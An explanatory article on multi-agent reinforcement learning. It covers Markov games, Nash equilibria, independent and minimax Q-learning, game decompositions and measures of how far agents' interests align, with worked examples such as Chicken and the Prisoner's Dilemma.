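# Multi-agent reinforcement learning: competition, cooperation and mixed interests

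## Background: several agents learning in one environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents learning by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent, or player, is a decision-maker with its own rule for choosing actions and its own reward, which is a number it receives after each action that scores the result. Examples of agents include software that steers a warehouse robot, a program that plays one side of a chess game, and a program that places orders in an electricity market.

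Researchers commonly divide the field by how the agents' rewards relate. In pure competition, two players have exactly opposed rewards, so one gains what the other loses. In pure cooperation, all agents receive the same reward at every step. In a mixed-sum game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Drivers sharing a road have mixed interests because none of them gains from a collision, yet each would like to get through the junction first. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) counts driving among the field's most challenging tasks for this reason.

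### One agent

The theory starts from a single agent. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (for a robot, say, its position and battery charge). The agent picks an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r = R(s,a,s')$. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. This is the Markov property, and a model with these parts is a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of the discounted return,

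$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that earns +10 for carrying its samples back to base. The rover can go straight down a steep slope, with equal chances of reaching base and of being destroyed in a fall (−10). Or it can take a detour past two sites. Each leg to a site takes a day (−1), and the rover gets stuck for good (−3) with probability 0.1 on the first leg and 0.2 on the second. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the detour is better because it is worth 4.1 and the slope 0. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 changes the objective but not the environment, and it shrinks the distant +10 so much that the detour is worth about −0.03 and the slope is better.

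Numbers such as 4.1 are values: expected returns from a given state, or from a given action in a given state. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could simply choose the highest-valued action everywhere. Usually it knows neither $T$ nor $R$ and has to estimate $Q^*$ from experience. Q-learning, the algorithm of Watkins and Dayan, does so with one update after every step:

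$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, form the update target. This target is a new sample of the action's value, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the rover is at the first site and estimates the value of driving on at 5. It receives a reward of $-1$ for reaching the second site, where the best action, going on to the base, has an estimated value of 10. The target is $-1 + 0.95 \times 10 = 8.5$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 5.35.

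Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). To keep exploring, the agent commonly takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The convergence result also depends on $T$ and $R$ staying fixed, an assumption that is easy to overlook when there is only one agent.

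### The Markov game

With several agents the standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It consists of

$$\langle\, I,\; S,\; A_1,\dots,A_n,\; T,\; R_1,\dots,R_n,\; \mu \,\rangle$$

- $I = \{1,\dots,n\}$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$.
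- $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. It depends on the joint action, so no agent controls it alone.
- $R_i(s,a,s')$ is the reward to agent $i$, and it too depends on what everyone does.
- $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

At every step, all agents see the state, act at the same time and receive their own rewards. Turn-based games such as chess also fit this description, because the player who is not to move has only one action, which does nothing.

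The general model reduces to a Markov decision process when there is only one agent, and to a matrix game when there are two players and only one state. A matrix game, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, is a table of the rewards for each joint action, and the players may play it once or repeatedly. One can also view the general model as a collection of matrix games, one per state, in which each joint action determines both the current rewards and which game comes next.

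The textbook by Albrecht and colleagues uses a foraging task as its running example. Robots on a grid collect items. Each robot and each item has a level, and robots next to an item can pick it up together if their levels add up to at least the item's. If every robot receives +1 whenever anyone picks something up, the game is purely cooperative. If only the robots that took part receive the reward, the game becomes mixed-sum, because a robot can gain by reaching low-level items first but needs help with high-level ones. The grid, actions and transitions are the same in both versions, since a game's class depends only on the reward functions $R_i$.

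Agents often see less than the full state. A poker player does not see the opponent's cards, and a car's sensors cannot detect what is behind a lorry. A partially observable stochastic game models such cases by adding, for each agent, a set of possible observations and a function $O_i(o_i \mid a,s)$, which gives the probability that agent $i$ observes $o_i$ once joint action $a$ has led to state $s$. A single observation may not be enough for a good choice, so the policy depends on the history of observations. A lone agent that knew $T$ and $O$ could keep an exact probability for every state and update it by Bayes' rule, though the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With other agents present, it would also have to infer what they have seen and done. Learning agents usually know none of these functions, and deep-learning systems often compress the history with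 a recurrent network, a neural network that carries information forward from step to step.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Many papers extend the single-agent goal to several agents by having each one maximise its own expected return. Stefano Albrecht objected in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (2021) that this makes the problem ill-posed. An agent's return depends on the other agents' policies, so nobody can tell whether a given policy meets the goal without knowing those policies.

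Game theory deals with this by first fixing what the others do. Let $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be agent $i$'s expected return when it follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. A best response is a policy that earns the most against those others:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i}\, U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy (one policy per agent) in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest.

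Two cars, A and B, meet on a narrow lane. Each driver either holds the middle or pulls over. The rewards below, with A's listed first, are the ones Albrecht and colleagues use for Chicken, a classic matrix game.

| | B holds | B pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **A pulls over** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If B pulls over, A's best response is to hold, which earns 7 instead of 6. If B holds, A does better to pull over, which earns 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so there are two equilibria in which one driver holds and the other pulls over. In a third equilibrium, each driver holds with probability 1/3. If B holds with probability $q$, holding earns A $7(1-q)$ on average and pulling over earns $2q + 6(1-q) = 6 - 4q$. The two are equal at $q = 1/3$, so any strategy is then a best response for A, and the same is true for B when A holds with probability 1/3. Each driver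 expects $14/3$, or about 4.67, in this equilibrium.

Both drivers would do better than this if both pulled over, getting 6 each. But that is not an equilibrium, because either driver could then take the middle and get 7. An equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every matrix game with finitely many actions has at least one such equilibrium, and Fink extended the result to Markov games in 1964.

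### Independent learning and the moving target

The simplest way to train several agents is to ignore that there are several. In independent learning each agent runs a single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, on its own actions and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. From agent $i$'s side the transition function is then

$$T_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, \langle a_i,a_{-i}\rangle) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

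with the other agents' policies $\pi_j$ inside it. When those agents learn, $T_i$ changes although $T$ does not, and the average reward for each action shifts in the same way. This is non-stationarity: the environment seems to one agent to change because the others are changing their policies.

In the lane example, let A and B be independent Q-learners who meet repeatedly. Because there is only one state and each meeting is a separate episode, the update reduces to $Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha[r - Q(a)]$. Suppose B at first holds the middle one time in ten. Holding then earns A $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$ on average, while pulling over earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.6$. A learns these values and settles on holding.

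B has been learning too. While A was still mostly pulling over, B found that holding gave it more reward, and it now holds eight times in ten. A's true average rewards have dropped to $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$ for holding and $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 6 = 2.8$ for pulling over, so its best response has flipped, even though the lane and the table of rewards have not changed. A's estimates are still 6.3 and 5.6. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average reward of 1.4, the next update lowers the estimate for holding to 5.81, still above 5.6, so A holds again. The update after that lowers it to about 5.37, and A switches. By then B may have started to pull over because it gets zero from each standoff, in which case A has given up the right action.

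Non-stationarity invalidates the convergence properties of most single-agent algorithms, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008). Independent learning can still succeed, however. In 2010, Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised version of independent Q-learning, with vanishingly small learning steps, on games with two players and two actions each. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the learners settle on an equilibrium in some classes of game and never settle in others, while in games like Chicken the outcome depends on further conditions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose single equilibrium is bad for both players, the learners can behave chaotically and still earn more on average than they would at the equilibrium.

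Independent learning can also work well in practice. Albrecht and colleagues trained two robots on an 11-by-11 foraging grid, first as independent Q-learners and then with a central Q-learner that picks both robots' actions. Over 50 runs, the independent pair learned faster because each robot had 6 actions to try in each state, while the central learner had 36 pairs of actions. Both methods ended with the optimal joint policy, which clears the grid in 13 steps. The robots have little to compete for in this small task, so the result is only weak evidence of how independent learning would handle sharper conflicts.

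Central learning removes the moving target, because no other agent is learning. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. Central learning also requires a communication channel to every agent and a single reward to maximise. Fully cooperative agents already share one, but when rewards differ, someone has to decide how to combine them, and there may be no combination that leads to an equilibrium.

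An agent learning a multi-player game needs other players to train with. A common way to supply them is self-play, which means training the agent against or alongside current or past copies of itself. (Some authors use the term more loosely, for any set-up in which all agents run the same learning algorithm.) The agent learns to exploit the weaknesses in its own play and then to remove them, and one policy can learn from the experience of all the copies. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached champion level this way in the early 1990s. Self-play requires the players' roles to be similar enough for one policy to fill them all.

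### How the three-way division arose

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 and gave a procedure for two players with opposed rewards that computes the value of every state by repeatedly sweeping over the states. Four decades later, *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought the model to researchers who until then had treated any second agent as a fixed part of the environment. The paper covers only two agents with diametrically opposed goals and introduces minimax-Q, a variant of Q-learning that assumes the opponent will choose the action that is worst for the learner.

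Littman told the story behind this in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019). He wanted to apply Q-learning to a video game called sumo, but saw that a good player needs some randomness to fake out the opponent, which Q-learning would not produce. He found out only afterwards that Shapley's convergence result predates the Markov decision process, which he dates to 1957. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of the single-agent model, but concluded that the single-agent model is a restriction of the older game model. He had also hoped to cover general-sum games, which place no restriction on how the agents' rewards relate, but had nothing concrete in time for the original paper.

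Work on the other cases appeared in 1998. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied agents with a common payoff. They compared independent learners with "joint action learners", which estimate the value of joint actions and count how often each partner has chosen each action. Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed general-sum rewards with the algorithm now known as Nash-Q, which replaces the maximum in Q-learning with an equilibrium value. In a summary of her thesis, *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (1998), Hu presented this as an extension of Littman's framework from two players with strictly opposite interests to two players who may have reason to cooperate. Littman later wrote several papers on the general-sum case himself and came to doubt that it can be meaningfully solved.

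Buşoniu and colleagues organised these separate lines of work by grouping algorithms first by task, as fully cooperative, fully competitive or mixed, and then by how far each algorithm takes account of the other learners. Starting with the task makes sense because the rewards affect how easily a learning goal can be defined. In a fully cooperative game, all agents can maximise the common return together. In any other game, their returns differ and depend on one another, so no agent can maximise its own independently, and it is hard to say what the learners should aim for.

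Later overviews kept some form of this division. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat team games and zero-sum games in separate chapters, and Albrecht and colleagues distinguish zero-sum, common-reward and general-sum games. Other surveys, including several listed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), focus on particular problems such as non-stationarity, communication, modelling other agents and teamwork with unfamiliar partners. Some of these problems arise in more than one reward class. For example, an independent learner's environment changes as the other agent learns, whether that agent shares its reward or opposes it.

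## What it means for agents' interests to be aligned

A Markov game is purely cooperative if all agents have the same reward function, $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n$, and purely competitive if it has two players and $R_1 + R_2 = 0$. These equations are easy to check, but the rewards can change without changing how the agents want to act. Some games therefore satisfy neither equation but are still fully cooperative or fully competitive in substance.

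The class of game determines how to judge a trained agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that, outside games with a common reward, an agent's return against its training opponents depends on both the policy and those opponents, so it does not measure the policy alone. For zero-sum games, the paper recommends exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can gain against the policy. For cooperative games, it recommends cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

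### Fully opposed interests

In a constant-sum game, the two players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$, as when two firms' market shares add up to 100%. Subtracting $c/2$ from each reward makes the game zero-sum. In a matrix game, this doesn't change the players' incentives, because each player loses the same amount whatever happens. In a Markov game, it is safe only if the players cannot affect how long the game lasts. Suppose two players divide one point at every step, and the game ends once both grab for the whole point. They receive one point in total for each step they play, so they have a common interest in keeping the game going. Subtracting half a point from each reward removes this common interest, because the total is then zero however long they play.

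A game is strictly competitive if any change of strategies that makes one player better off makes the other worse off. For example, if we triple one player's rewards in a zero-sum game, the rewards no longer sum to zero, but each player still ranks all combinations of strategies as before, so the game is still strictly competitive. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that every strictly competitive matrix game can be turned into a zero-sum game by rescaling the players' rewards by positive factors and adding constants.

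Their result depends on letting the players randomise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines pure conflicting interest more loosely, as a situation in which whenever one agent's payoff rises, the other's falls. Three outcomes worth (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3) to the two players fit this definition because the players rank them in opposite orders. But a coin toss between the two extreme outcomes is worth 1.5 on average to each player, and both would rather have the 2 for certain. Both want to avoid the gamble, so rankings of the outcomes alone cannot establish that a game is purely competitive.

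### Shared interests and potential games

Identical rewards also have a looser relative. In a potential game, a single function $\phi$ tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action. Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s reward in a matrix game. Then for every agent $i$, every pair of its actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$, and all actions $a_{-i}$ of the others,

$$u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \phi(a_i, a_{-i})$$

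If all agents receive the same reward, that reward serves as $\phi$. But agents in a potential game may receive quite different rewards. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) defines a potential game as the sum of a common-reward game and a "nonstrategic" game, in which no player's own action affects its own reward. For example, a bonus that player 1 receives whenever player 2 picks a certain action is nonstrategic, because it raises player 1's reward but gives player 1 no reason to act differently.

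Learning is comparatively easy in potential games. Suppose the agents take turns switching to a better action. Each switch raises $\phi$ by as much as it raises that agent's reward. If there are finitely many joint actions, $\phi$ cannot rise forever, so the switching must stop at a joint action where no agent gains by changing alone. Every finite potential game therefore has a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises, and this process finds one.

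### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Most games are neither competitive nor cooperative, even in these looser senses. One way to describe such a game is to break it into a part of each kind. Let the matrix $A$ hold player 1's rewards and $B$ player 2's. Then

$$(A, B) = \left(\tfrac{A+B}{2},\, \tfrac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{A-B}{2},\, -\tfrac{A-B}{2}\right)$$

Every two-player matrix game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of two games, one in which the players receive identical rewards and one in which their rewards are exactly opposed.

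The Prisoner's Dilemma is a good test. Each player either cooperates or defects. Each receives a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. The table lists player 1's reward first.

| | Rewards | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
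| **Only player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the shared part, cooperating is better by 0.5 if the other player cooperates and by 1.5 if the other defects. In the opposed part, defecting is better by 2.5 either way. The opposed part outweighs the shared one, so a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does.

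Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used this split to define the coco value (short for cooperative-competitive), a proposal for dividing the gains from cooperation. Rong and Halpern (2018) explain how to compute it in *Cooperative Equilibrium*. Let $a$ be the largest entry in the shared part, and let $z$ be the most that player 1 can guarantee itself in the opposed part. The coco value is $(a+z,\ a-z)$. The players choose the joint action with the largest total reward, and a side payment then adjusts their shares to reflect the strength of each player's position in the opposed part. In the dilemma, $a = 3$, and $z = 0$ because the players' positions are symmetric, so the coco value is (3, 3).

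Kalai and Kalai proved that no other rule satisfies a particular set of five conditions. One condition is that the players' total payoff is as large as possible. Another is that removing one of a player's actions never raises that player's value. In 2013 Sodomka, Hilliard, Littman and Greenwald extended the idea to Markov games with an algorithm called Coco-Q. But the value can't be used to predict what self-interested learners will do, because it assumes binding agreements. In Rong and Halpern's version, each player gives a trusted third party a proposed joint action, a side payment and a backup action. If the proposals match, the third party enforces the deal. Otherwise the players use their backup actions.

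The split also depends on the units of reward. Suppose player 2's rewards in the dilemma double. Every best response stays the same, so defection is still dominant. But the shared value of mutual cooperation is now $(3+6)/2 = 4.5$, while that of defection by player 2 alone is $(0+10)/2 = 5$. The shared part is therefore highest when player 2 exploits player 1, rather than when both cooperate. The opposed part is now worth −0.5 to player 1, so the coco value is (4.5, 5.5). To reach it, player 2 alone defects, collects 10 and pays 4.5 to player 1.

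If the rewards are money, this is reasonable, because the pair earns the most in total when player 2 defects. Rong and Halpern assume that payoffs are in dollars, which both players value equally. In reinforcement learning, however, a programmer often chooses each agent's rewards separately, so the ratio between the two scales may be meaningless.

The split is still useful for studying learning. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, analysed multiplicative weights, a rule by which each player shifts probability towards the actions with the highest cumulative reward. They asked whether a small region of starting points expands as the players learn. This depends on the sign of a function that is positive for zero-sum games and negative for games with identical rewards. For any other two-player game, the function is the sum of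 its values for the two parts. When the opposed part dominates, the region expands exponentially, and tiny initial differences, even rounding errors, grow into large ones. For an "optimistic" variant of the rule, the signs are reversed, so this chaos arises when the shared part dominates.

### An easy game with a bad outcome

The dilemma is also a potential game, with $\phi = 0$ for mutual cooperation, $\phi = 2$ when exactly one player defects, and $\phi = 3$ for mutual defection. The first player to defect gains 2 and the second gains 1, so the change in $\phi$ always equals the defector's gain. The players' total reward falls from 6 to 5 to 2 over the same steps. Learners that keep improving their own rewards therefore increase $\phi$ until both defect, and each receives 1 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

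The agents' incentives in a potential game are all consistent with one function, but that function need not measure what is good for them. Such agents therefore do not necessarily have aligned interests in the everyday sense.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) decomposes games in a different way that makes this gap visible. It represents a game as a graph with a node for each joint action and an edge between any two nodes that differ in only one player's action. Each edge is labelled with the gain to the player who switches. The graph of the prisoner's dilemma is a square. Going around it from mutual cooperation, player 1 defects (+2), player 2 defects (+1), player 1 returns to cooperating (−1), and player 2 does the same (−2). The gains sum to zero, as they must around any loop if a potential exists.

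In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Whoever is losing gains 2 points by switching, which makes the other player the loser. After four such switches the players are back where they started, but their gains from switching add up to 8 rather than zero. If the loser always switches, this cycle never ends.

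Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game is the sum of three parts in exactly one way:

- The **nonstrategic** part contains what a player receives because of the others' actions alone. For each combination of the others' actions, it is the average of the player's rewards over its own actions.
- The **potential** part is a game whose gains all come from a single function, the one that fits the original gains best.
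- The **harmonic** part contains the remaining gains, which run in cycles. Matching Pennies and ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors are entirely harmonic.

For the dilemma, the harmonic part is zero and the others are as follows.

| | Potential part | Nonstrategic part |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | −1, −1 | 4, 4 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | −0.5, 1 | 0.5, 4 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 1, −0.5 | 4, 0.5 |
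| **Both defect** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The potential part contains all of the incentive to defect. The nonstrategic part contains the harm that defecting does to the other player. In this part, a player receives 4 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects, regardless of the player's own action.

One argument for this decomposition is that its parts correspond to how self-interested players behave. Potential games always have an equilibrium without randomisation. Harmonic games almost never do, but they always have one in which every player chooses among its actions with equal probability. The nonstrategic part doesn't affect which joint policies are equilibria, but it greatly affects how good they are. Candogan and colleagues show that changing this part alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another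 doing worse.

The split into shared and opposed parts mixes these things together. Removing the nonstrategic part from the dilemma leaves a game with the same best responses, in which mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 0.5 and mutual cooperation gives each −1. This game is no longer a dilemma. Its shared part is highest at mutual defection, whereas the original's was highest at mutual cooperation, even though a self-interested learner has the same incentives in both games.

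The opposed part of a game does not always lead players to chase each other's choices. In the dilemma's opposed part, defecting gains 2.5 whatever the other player does, so neither player has any reason to respond to the other. That zero-sum game is also a potential game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet found that two-player games equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-reward game almost always have a strictly dominant strategy. For this reason, they put games with both equivalences in a separate component.

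The decomposition also gives a distance from any game to the nearest potential game, whose equilibria are easier to find. If rewards in the two games differ by at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ in the original game by deviating from an equilibrium of the potential game.

Candogan and colleagues' decomposition can also change when one player's rewards are rescaled. If player 2's rewards are doubled, the gains around the dilemma's square are +2, +2, −1 and −4, which sum to −1. The game therefore no longer has an exact potential and now has a small harmonic part, though defection is still dominant. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader notion of equivalence, which allows each player's rewards to be multiplied by a separate positive factor and any nonstrategic term to be added. Neither change affects best responses,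 and the doubled dilemma still counts as equivalent to a common-reward game.

Chen and colleagues needed the broader notion to study fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past play. It converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can cycle forever in others. Every two-player game is a sum of parts on which fictitious play converges, so Shapley's result means that convergence on the parts doesn't guarantee convergence on the whole game. Chen and colleagues proved that if a game is equivalent to a zero-sum or a common-reward game, fictitious play converges on every weighted combination of its potential and harmonic parts.

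### How common each class is

Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. They use Robinson and Goforth's taxonomy of games with two players and two actions each, which considers only how each player ranks the four outcomes. There are $24 \times 24 = 576$ pairs of rankings, but relabelling either player's actions does not produce a new game, which leaves $576/4 = 144$ distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues report that the vast majority of these contain some common interest. If their definitions are applied strictly, player 2's ranking is the exact reverse of player 1's in $24/4 = 6$ games and identical to it in another 6, so the remaining 132 are mixed. Even in the 6 games of conflict, only the rankings are opposed, and some payoffs consistent with those rankings would give the players a gamble that both want to avoid.

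A count of possible games is weak evidence about real ones, because nothing suggests that the 144 games occur equally often. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is rare in real life. They add that when there are three players, at least two will typically have a reason to cooperate, if only against the other one.

Dafoe and colleagues have more direct evidence about research. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by type of interest, then looked at which types other papers cited. Work on conflict received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. The data predate 2021 and, as they acknowledge, keywords are a crude way to sort papers, but sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.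 Their explanation is that two-player zero-sum games are unusually tractable, because a linear program solves them in polynomial time and the solution comes with a worst-case guarantee.

### Degrees of alignment

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) propose a score for how closely agents' interests align in a matrix game. They shift and rescale each agent's rewards to a standard form, measure how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that cares about the total reward, and give more weight to agents with larger rewards. The score is 1 only if all agents have identical preferences. With the normalisation they use in their experiments, a zero-sum game scores 0 and the dilemma about 0.08. Doubling player 2's rewards raises the dilemma's score to about 0.18, so this score also depends on the units of reward.

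A high alignment score limits the gap between the best average reward the agents could jointly achieve (3 in the dilemma) and the average if each could have its favourite outcome (5). It does not ensure that the agents will come close to the achievable best. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of two-player games in which alignment approaches 1 as the number of actions grows, yet welfare at the only equilibrium is close to the lowest possible. They conclude that good outcomes also depend on the agents' ability to cooperate, which they measure separately.

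Alignment can also be measured by how much of their rewards the agents would have to share before they all cooperated. Suppose each agent keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which no agent gains by defecting. In the dilemma, against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting $5s$, so $s$ can be at most 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $5(1-s)$ and defecting 1, so $s$ can be at most 0.8. The level is therefore 0.6. Sharing shrinks the opposed part of the game by a factor of $2s-1$, which is 0.2 at $s = 0.6$. When the other player cooperates, the 2.5 that a player gains by defecting in the opposed part then falls to 0.5, which equals its loss in the shared part.

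Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended this measure to Markov games. Agents in these games have far too many policies to compare one by one, so the method estimates the level by training. Agents first learn selfishly, then continue training as $s$ is lowered in steps. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward is statistically no worse than the best observed. In one game with seven agents, the average total was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when it kept 29%, so the estimated level is 0.29. The lowest possible level with seven agents is 1/7, or about 0.14, where every agent is maximising the total reward.

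Such an estimate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game. If agents fail to cooperate because they never discover how, their interests will look more opposed than they are. Willis and colleagues try to limit this error by starting with one agent and adding the others gradually, so that the agents learn how the environment works before they have to deal with one another.

A single measure of alignment for a whole Markov game also hides how alignment varies between states. In the mixed-sum version of the foraging task, two robots have the same interests when the only item nearby takes both of them to collect, and competing interests when either could collect it alone. Their actions also affect which of these situations comes next, so the rewards in the current state don't fully determine their interests. For the same reason, the game in each state can have a potential even when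 the Markov game as a whole has none.

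## Pure competition between two players: what can be guaranteed

When two players' rewards are exactly opposed, a single number describes what each of them can secure. Let $A$ be the matrix of player 1's rewards in a matrix game, so that player 2 receives $-A$. If player 1 picks rows with probabilities $p$ and player 2 picks columns with probabilities $q$, player 1 earns $p^\top A q$ on average. Player 1 can look for the $p$ with the best worst case, and player 2 for the $q$ that limits player 1 the most. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both searches lead to the same number:

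$$\max_p \min_q\, p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p\, p^\top A q \;=\; v$$

By the minimax theorem, the game has a value $v$. Player 1 has a policy that earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, even one who knows the policy's probabilities. Player 2 has a policy that concedes at most $v$ on average, whatever Player 1 does. Any two such policies form a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium consists of two such policies.

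It also follows that the players can mix and match equilibria. Suppose $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$p'^\top A q \;\le\; p^\top A q \;\le\; p^\top A q' \;\le\; p'^\top A q' \;\le\; p'^\top A q$$

The first inequality holds because $p$ is a best response to $q$, and the second because $q$ is a best response to $p$. The other two hold for the same reasons in the other equilibrium. The chain ends where it began, so all four payoffs are equal, and $p$ paired with $q'$ is also an equilibrium. Combining strategies from different equilibria can fail for the drivers on the narrow lane. If each driver holds the middle, as that driver does in one of the equilibria, they block each other and get nothing. In a zero-sum game, a player can compute its half of an equilibrium alone, without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen.

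### Rock-paper-scissors as a linear program

Littman used rock-paper-scissors to show how to compute such a policy. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who wants to earn at least $V$ per game on average needs probabilities that satisfy

$$x_P - x_S \ge V, \qquad x_S - x_R \ge V, \qquad x_R - x_P \ge V, \qquad x_R + x_P + x_S = 1$$

The three inequalities cover an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in turn. An opponent who mixes these actions only averages the three results, so no other conditions are needed. Finding the largest possible $V$ is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently, but this one is small enough to solve by hand. Adding the inequalities gives $0 \ge 3V$, so $V$ cannot exceed 0. With $V = 0$, the inequalities become $x_P \ge x_S \ge x_R \ge x_P$, so all three probabilities must be 1/3.

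The probabilities need not be equal. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the reward and the loss whenever someone plays paper. The same method gives 0.4 for rock, 0.2 for paper and 0.4 for scissors. A careful player chooses paper less often, even though it wins twice as much as before, because it also loses twice as much to scissors.

A strategy that guarantees a result against every opponent can win less against a weak opponent than another strategy would. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every time, but it would lose to an opponent who played scissors.

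### Minimax-Q line by line

In a zero-sum Markov game, each state has a matrix game of its own. Let $Q(s,a,o)$ be the value to the agent of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while the opponent takes action $o$, if both play optimally afterwards. For a fixed $s$ these numbers form a matrix, and the value $V(s)$ of the state is the value of that matrix game. Littman's minimax-Q learns both from experience:

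1. Set every $Q(s,a,o)$ and $V(s)$ to 1, give all actions in each state equal probability in the policy $\pi$, and set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 1.
2. In state $s$, take a random action with some fixed probability. Otherwise draw an action from $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
3. Observe the opponent's action $o$, the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$, and update $Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$.
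4. Solve the linear program for state $s$. The new $\pi(s,\cdot)$ is the distribution that maximises $\min_{o'} \sum_{a'} \pi(s,a')\,Q(s,a',o')$.
5. Set $V(s)$ to that maximum.
6. Multiply $\alpha$ by a number slightly below 1 and return to step 2.

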